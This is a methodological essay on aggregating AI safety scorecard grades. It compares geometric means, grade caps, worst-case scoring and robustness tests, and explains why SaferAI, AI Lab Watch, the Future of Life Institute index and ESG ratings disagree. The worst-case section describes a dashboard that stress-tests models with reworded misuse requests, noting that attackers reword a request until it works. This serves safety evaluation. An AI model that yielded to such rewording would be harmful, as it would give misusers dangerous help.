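The first bracket is the same number for every framework, so it can't change their order. Suppose one framework scores 4 for effectiveness and 2 for each of the other categories, while another scores 4 for adherence and 2 for the others. Both products are 16, so they tie even if effectiveness has a hundred times the weight of adherence.

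The repair is to use the weights as exponents that add up to 1, which turns the formula into a weighted geometric mean:

overall score = Effectiveness^(weight 1) × Adherence^(weight 2) × Assurance^(weight 3)

With exponents of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the framework that is strong on effectiveness scores 2.83 and the other scores 2.38.

A public dashboard of AI test results already uses exponents in this way. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, combine a model's safety score with a measure of its capability, on the view that a more capable model can do more damage:

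score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

Users set w with a slider. Suppose model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and model B scores 60 and 20. With w at 0, A leads 80 to 60. With w at 0.5, B leads 69 to 57.

Multiplying the category scores gives an overall score of 0 to any framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria, however good its other grades are. But if each category's score is the average of its criteria, a high grade can still offset a low one within the same category. A framework with an F for credibility and an A for everything else gets 2.5 for effectiveness and 5 for each of the other two categories. With equal exponents, its overall score is 3.97, almost exactly a B.

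Multiplying all seven criteria would close that gap but create a worse problem. Four of the five hypothetical frameworks have at least one F, so all four would get the same score of 0. So would six of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, which have at least one F among their six domain grades. A geometric mean of the published letter grades gives Anthropic 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87, but it gives Meta, which got a D+ from the institute, the same 0 as Mistral.

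Exact scores would avoid some of these ties, since an F covers every score below 0.7, but small differences near zero would have large effects on the geometric mean. Meta's geometric mean would be about 0.80 if its exact score in its one failed domain were 0.1, and about 1.08 if that score were 0.6. The same difference would change its plain average by only 0.08.

Products of grades are already suspect because the distances between tiers are unknown. They also depend on what number an F gets, because letter grades have no natural zero. For example, one framework might get an F in one category and an A in the other two, while another gets three Es. If the grades from F to A count as 0 to 5, the products are 0 and 1, so the second framework scores higher. If they count as 1 to 6, the products are 36 and 8, so the first scores higher. Adding a point to every grade doesn't change the order of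 plain averages, because it raises each average by one point.

Designers can soften the effect of zeros on a geometric mean by shifting the scores before averaging. When Adeleke and colleagues tested a geometric mean, they added 50 to scores that ran from 0 to 100, calculated the mean, and subtracted 50 again. For two equally weighted scores of 0 and 80, the ordinary geometric mean is 0, the plain average is 40, and the shifted version gives 30.6. A larger shift would bring the result closer to 40. The designer therefore chooses how severely to penalize imbalance, and a reader who sees only "geometric mean" won't know how large the shift was.

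### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income in its Human Development Index. It converts each of the three into a score from 0 to 1. In 2010, it switched from taking the ordinary average of the scores to using their geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them.

UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* give two main reasons for replacing the plain average with a geometric mean. A high score in one dimension no longer fully compensates for a low score in another, and a 1% fall in any of the three scores now has the same effect on the total. The change makes little difference for a country with fairly even scores. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, and a plain average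 would be 0.525.

Zimbabwe's average income in the 2010 index was $176 per person, barely above the $163 that UNDP then counted as zero, so its income score was about 0.01. When one score is that low, improvements in the others add little to the total. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. It was about $9,000 per person in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe, so a policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year but raised their incomes by 52 cents would have raised the country's score.

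Rodríguez, who was UNDP's head of research on the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, which a plain average can't express. He also argued that Ravallion's figures shouldn't be read as the value of a year of life, because the index measures what people are able to do. The figures are so high in rich countries, he said, because extra income there adds very little to what people can do. He added that the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's.

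Ravallion agreed that the old index let high scores offset low ones too much, but in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) he objected to the particular remedy. He preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which gives less credit for gains at the top of each scale but still adds the scores, so an extra year of life is worth the same whatever a country's income.

In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) wanted UNDP to return from the geometric mean to the plain average. UNDP had said that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed, but Anand showed that the geometric mean can hide them. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first score to 0.8 lifts the plain average from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at 0. He also cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the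 next-lowest country. UNDP has kept the geometric mean, but it now sets the zero for income at $100, which is below any country's average in recent history.

The critics mainly argue that a year of life is valuable in itself, however poor the country. This argument doesn't apply to a company's adherence to its safety framework, because adherence should count for almost nothing when the framework's effectiveness is close to zero.

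Assurance differs from the other two criteria because a company could keep its risks acceptable without letting outsiders check. Multiplying all three grades would still give that company a 0. A sensible formula might therefore multiply effectiveness by adherence and report assurance separately, to indicate how far to trust the other two grades. This formula would still have the drawback in Anand's example, because a company with an F for effectiveness would get no credit for improving its adherence. The company would at least have a strong reason to work on effectiveness first.

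### A minimum grade on essential criteria

Organisers can also choose a few criteria that no framework may fail. For example, the 2024 rubric could cap the overall grade at the lower of the grades for credibility and robustness. The framework with two Fs would then get an F, and so would one with an F for credibility alone. Four of the five hypothetical frameworks would drop one tier from the grade nearest their plain average.

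Unlike a product, this rule can apply its cap without assigning numbers to the tiers, because the lower of a B and a D is a D no matter how far apart the tiers are. The rule does assume that a D for credibility is about as bad as a D for robustness, which is reasonable here because the rubric uses the same tier descriptions for every criterion.

The drawback of a cap is that one domain's grade can determine the overall grade. If the Future of Life Institute capped each company's overall grade at its grade for existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would get an F. Those grades may fairly reflect how ready the industry is, but they hide most of the differences between the companies. Someone more worried about present harms would also choose a different essential domain.

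Taking the lowest grade also makes grading errors matter more, because it tends to pick out grades that are too low by accident. Suppose a framework deserves a C on every criterion and the panel's average for each has a standard error of 0.53 tiers, the earlier estimate for seven graders like the psychiatrists. If the errors are independent, the lowest grade will on average be about 0.3 tiers below a C when it is taken from two criteria, and about 0.7 tiers below when it is taken from all seven criteria. The list of essential criteria should therefore be short, and organisers should assign their best graders to it.

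Adeleke and colleagues use a milder version of the same idea. They multiply a country's final score by 0.96 if its government uses one AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, by 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more. The penalty is easy to see, but it is too weak for a practice that really is unacceptable, and it stops growing at four systems. A country with 80 points and ten such systems ends up with 72, ahead of a country with 70 points and none.

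### Worst-case scoring

A minimum grade is a company's grade on its weakest criterion. Worst-case scoring similarly measures how badly something performs under the least favourable conditions tested.

Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard lets readers compare average and worst-case scores for 18 AI models. It uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, which they grouped under four risks from the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They reworded each item in several ways and also embedded it in a simulated job, with instructions and documents. The average view counts all these versions, while the worst-case view averages only a model's lowest score on each item.

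Every model did worse in the worst-case view, by between 14.8 and 36.6 points out of 100. Three models show what an average can hide:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Llama's average is good, but on many items it responded badly to at least one version of the request. Someone trying to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it works, so the worst response to each item is a better measure of that risk than the average.

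The order of the models hardly changed, though. No model moved more than two places, and the rank correlation between the two views is 0.99, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Worst-case scoring mattered far more for judging how safe the models are than for deciding which is safest.

A worst-case score also falls as testers try more versions, so it is comparable only between models that faced the same tests. Faulty rewrites can distort it too, because a rewrite that accidentally tests something harder can set the score for its item. A person who checked 96 of the rewritten items found that 83% tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The result is also not literally the worst case, because averaging the items' lowest scores lets good results on some items offset terrible results on others.

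Experts could grade a safety framework's credibility separately for each type of danger. A framework might deserve a B for biological weapons, a B for cyberattacks and an E for loss of control. Its average would be a C, but the E matters because any one of these dangers could cause a catastrophe. Publishing both the average and the lowest grade would be better than choosing one. Most of the 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard said they could tell which view they were looking at, although only 10 felt they understood what the scores don't represent.

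### Which positions survive a change of method?

No formula is clearly right, so the OECD handbook recommends testing how robust the results are. Designers recalculate the scores with different weights, formulas, scales and sets of indicators, then report how much each rank changes. They use sensitivity analysis to identify which of those choices caused the changes.

The five hypothetical frameworks make a small example. An A counts as 5 points and an F as 0, and the letter in brackets is the nearest grade:

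| Method | Framework 1 | Framework 2 | Framework 3 | Framework 4 | Framework 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of seven criteria | 1.29 (E) | 1.71 (D) | 1.57 (D) | 1.14 (E) | 3.00 (C) |
| Half the weight on effectiveness, a quarter on each other category | 1.33 (E) | 1.75 (D) | 1.58 (D) | 0.88 (E) | 2.96 (C) |
| Geometric mean of three categories | 1.26 (E) | 1.65 (D) | 1.59 (D) | 0.79 (E) | 2.97 (C) |
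| Geometric mean of seven criteria | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 2.67 (C) |
| Plain average, capped by credibility and robustness | E | E | E | F | D |
| Lowest of seven grades | F | F | F | F | E |

Framework 5 comes first under every method, and Framework 4 never beats any of the others. A publisher could report both positions with confidence, but not Framework 5's grade, which ranges from C to E depending on the method.

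Adeleke and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 47 versions of their index. They produced 42 by combining seven ways of scaling the data with three sets of weights and two formulas. The other five used only the order of the countries. Rankings were stable at the top and bottom but shifted in the middle. Norway stayed first throughout the published ranges. China, in 42nd place, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, in 77th, from 48th to 79th. About a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

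Those ranges are narrower than they could be because they come from only 15 of the versions, all of which use plain averages, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues found that the geometric mean changed the order most, especially with equal weights, because many countries have scores of zero. They excluded it because the index is meant to let high scores compensate for low ones. That is consistent, but it means the ranges show how uncertain the ranks are only for readers who already accept that choice.

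Changing the weights or the averaging method barely changed the ranking in another index. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. With equal weights, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.995. With a geometric mean, it was 0.982, and the largest move was Italy's fall from 24th to 29th.

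One reason for the difference is that Rost's six categories tend to rise and fall together, much like the domains of the *AI Safety Index*. A single underlying factor accounts for 71% of the variation in Rost's categories. The test also changed the weights much less. Rost's original weights are all 15% or 20%, so making them equal changes none by more than 3.3 percentage points, while equal weights in Adeleke and colleagues' index would cut the weight on AI policy from 60% to 33%. A high rank correlation is reassuring only if the designer tried weights that a serious critic might propose.

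Rost tried one extreme set of weights, with 30% on each of two categories and 10% on each of the other four. The rank correlation was still 0.957, but ten of the 31 jurisdictions moved to a different tier of readiness. The order changed less than the grades, as it did with Emmerson and colleagues' models and the hypothetical frameworks.

The scoring was a bigger source of uncertainty than the weights. Rost used AI models to produce the scores, had people review them, and repeated the process at least three times for 15 jurisdictions. The Netherlands' total ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. It is 19th in the published ranking with 32.35, but its highest total would have put it ahead of the United Kingdom, which came first with 49.

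## Why do scorecards of the same companies disagree?

Two organisations can grade the same company at about the same time and get quite different results. Meta and Google DeepMind are the clearest example. Stelling and colleagues, scoring for SaferAI, put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website where Zach Stein-Perlman scored what AI companies were doing to avert catastrophes, put Google DeepMind ahead by 21% to 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also put it well ahead in July 2025, by 1.76 to 1.06.

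All three scorecards cover five of the same companies:

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, 13 July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.23 | 0.65 |

Only the last column is recent. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. (Stelling and colleagues quote its score for Google DeepMind as 20%, probably from a slightly different version.) Scores from different dates can disagree because companies change. For example, xAI's score in the index roughly halved in a year.

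The scorecards all rank Anthropic first, and their 2025 scores correlate with one another at 0.72 to 0.92. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because they cover only five companies, which differ a lot. The scorecards also share some evidence. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research and SaferAI's material on frameworks.

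### Why Meta beat Google DeepMind only once

Scorecards can differ in what they cover, how they score each item, and how much weight they give it. Stelling and colleagues attribute their unusual result mainly to coverage. They scored only the commitments in each company's framework, while the other two scorecards also considered factors such as safety research and companies' published reports on their models. Meta's framework was more explicit about how risks could lead to harm and about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

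AI Lab Watch's category scores support this explanation. They put Google DeepMind 16.4 points ahead of Meta before rounding. Risk assessment, where DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, accounted for 7.6 of those points. Work that advances safety research, where DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%, accounted for another 3.9. SaferAI gave no credit for published research, and it scored companies on the tests they promised to run rather than the tests they had run.

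The July 2026 index provides similar evidence. Google DeepMind's letter grade is better than Meta's in all six domains, but the gap is smallest for safety frameworks, the one domain that matches SaferAI's coverage. Google DeepMind got a C there and Meta a C-, compared with a B- and a D+ in information sharing.

A change in coverage may also partly explain a reversal in SaferAI's own ratings. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 round, which used all public documents. Meta moved ahead in 2025, after SaferAI had narrowed its coverage to frameworks. But the companies' policies had also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the reversal came from the narrower coverage.

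Scoring probably also explains some of the disagreement. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ for their frameworks, which fits SaferAI's nearly equal scores. In December 2025, the institute's grades were a C+ for Google DeepMind and a D+ for Meta, a full grade point apart. By July 2026, most of that gap had closed. Revised frameworks could explain these changes, but so could a different panel or a shift in how strictly its members graded.

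Weights explain very little of the disagreement between scorecards. Google DeepMind led Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights could have put Meta ahead. Equal weights would have given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 4%, almost the same as the published scores. In SaferAI's scorecard, weights can change which company comes first because their scores are close. Meta leads on three of the four dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for more than about a third of the total, instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would move ahead. But no set of weights could give it a lead of more than seven points, which is far smaller than its lead on AI Lab Watch.

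The line between coverage and scoring is not always clear. Suppose one scorecard checks whether a company promises to test its models and another checks whether it has tested them. An analyst could treat these as two subjects, which makes the disagreement a matter of coverage, or as two ways of scoring one subject, risk assessment. Any calculation of how much coverage and scoring each contribute to the disagreement depends on this choice.

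### Does the index penalise open models?

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, also disputes the index's coverage, and told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. It said customers can add whatever safety controls they need because it releases its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that power.

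The complaint has some basis. One of the index's nine indicators for current harms is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that lets anyone download its weights has much less control over such training. The index has no indicator specifically for releasing weights, although its indicator for supporting outside safety research includes access to models.

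But the safeguards indicator can't explain Mistral's position. If the experts weighted all nine indicators equally, raising Mistral from an F to an A+ on that indicator would add at most 0.08 to its overall score of 0.33, leaving it last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. The experts choose their own weights, so the indicator may have counted for more. But even an A+ for the whole domain would raise Mistral's overall score to at most 1.05, still below Meta's.

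Mistral also got an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. Releasing model weights doesn't stop a company from writing a safety framework. Meta has also released weights, and it had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that had promised to publish one but hadn't.

A scorecard that covers different topics can favour open developers. In the 2025 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers that release their weights outscored the eight that don't, overall and in every domain. Mistral didn't benefit much because it scored zero on basic information about its models, such as their size and components. Mistral's broader argument about concentrated power is a reason to consider adding a criterion, but it isn't evidence that the experts misjudged the company on the existing criteria.

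### Six agencies and 924 companies

Nobody has measured how much coverage, scoring and weights each contribute to disagreements between AI safety scorecards. The best comparable evidence comes from finance, where agencies sell ratings of how companies handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI.

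Six ESG rating agencies all rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.67. Credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99 between agencies. The ESG agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Berg and colleagues found only 15 companies that all six agencies placed in their top fifth, out of a possible 184.

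The agencies used 709 indicators in total, organised in incompatible ways. To compare the ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories by subject. They created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same subject, such as water or lobbying, and gave each remaining indicator its own category. Only ten categories, including energy, pay and product safety, appeared in all six ratings.

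They then averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score for every company. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, but the agencies' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. For lobbying, the scores from one pair of agencies were negatively correlated.

Berg and colleagues next estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The estimated weights accounted for 79 to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the agency. The 2020 draft then splits the gap between any two agencies' ratings of a company, A's minus B's, into three parts:

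gap = coverage + scoring + weighting

coverage = A's weighted scores in categories only A uses − B's weighted scores in categories only B uses

scoring = sum over shared categories of (A's score − B's score) × common weight

weighting = the rest of the gap

The common weights are a compromise that fits both agencies' ratings as well as possible. With the same weights applied to both sets of scores, any remaining difference comes from how the agencies scored the company.

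For example, Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52 standard deviations above average, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. Differences in scoring contributed 0.77 to this gap of about 1.6, differences in weighting 0.42 and differences in coverage 0.41. Their different scores for executive pay alone accounted for about a third of the gap.

In the published version, scoring accounts for 56% of the divergence between agencies, coverage for 38% and weights for 6%. Berg and colleagues got similar results with a standards board's categories and with data from 2017. The split between scoring and coverage is less certain than the low share for weights, because under a second method in the 2020 draft, coverage and scoring mattered about equally and weights again mattered far less.

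The result also depends on how broadly the researchers define a category. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common, and coverage would have explained all of the disagreement.

### The rater effect

An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in other categories too, even after Berg and colleagues allowed for how well the company did in each category across all the agencies. This "rater effect", a form of the halo effect, accounts for some of the disagreement about scoring and explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

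The 2020 draft suggests one possible cause. Agencies usually assign each analyst a set of companies instead of a set of categories, so one person's opinion of a company can influence all of its scores.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute divide the work by subject instead. This should weaken the rater effect but won't remove it, because one person may still grade the same company on several subjects. An organisation's shared opinion of a company could also affect the company's scores, whoever grades it.

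### What carries over to AI safety

Judging by the finance results, using the same weights in AI scorecards would probably do little to make them agree. The percentages probably don't carry over, because all six ESG agencies were trying to rate a company's overall conduct. SaferAI deliberately grades one document per company, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades almost everything a company does about safety, so coverage likely explains a larger share of the disagreement between those two than it does among the ESG agencies.

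Berg and colleagues measured how much agencies disagreed with one another, which doesn't show how accurate any of them were. In a later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check against, unlike credit ratings, which predict whether a borrower will default. AI safety grades have the same problem. A company that ranks high on every scorecard may still be unsafe, and a scorecard that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily wrong.

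Equal weighting can also be harmful even though weights explain only 6% of the disagreement, because a flaw that all scorecards share doesn't make them disagree. If every organisation used the 2024 rubric and weighted its seven criteria equally, weights would explain none of the disagreement, but each organisation would still give about a B to the framework with Fs for credibility and robustness.

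Differences in weights can also matter for a single company even when they account for a small share of the disagreement overall. In the 2020 draft, they shifted the gap between two agencies by 0.34 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.54 for scoring and 0.48 for coverage. These shifts partly cancelled one another, but not for Barrick Gold, where weights made up about a quarter of the gap.

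### How to run the same test on AI scorecards

Researchers would first need each scorecard's separate scores for every company. SaferAI has already published its scores, but the Future of Life Institute would have to ask its experts to grade each indicator. Otherwise, the researchers would have to compare whole domains.

They would also need a shared list of categories, preferably written by people who don't work for any of the scorecards. The line between promising a test and running one is easy to dispute, so they should repeat the analysis with a second list that draws it differently. All the scores should describe the companies on about the same date, because otherwise a change to a company's framework could look like a disagreement between graders.

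SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have only five companies in common, but both publish their weights, so researchers could break down the gap between their scores for each company directly. Berg and colleagues needed hundreds of companies because they had to estimate weights that the agencies hadn't fully disclosed. With only five companies, the resulting percentages would describe those companies and not AI scorecards in general.

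Berg and colleagues had to combine the choice of indicators and the judgement of the people applying them in a single figure for scoring. Separating the two would require two teams to score the same documents independently with the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute is already close to this, since the four indicators in its safety frameworks domain correspond to SaferAI's four dimensions. If its experts graded those four indicators separately, using the same versions of the frameworks as SaferAI, and the institute published the averages, anyone could see where they disagree with SaferAI's graders.
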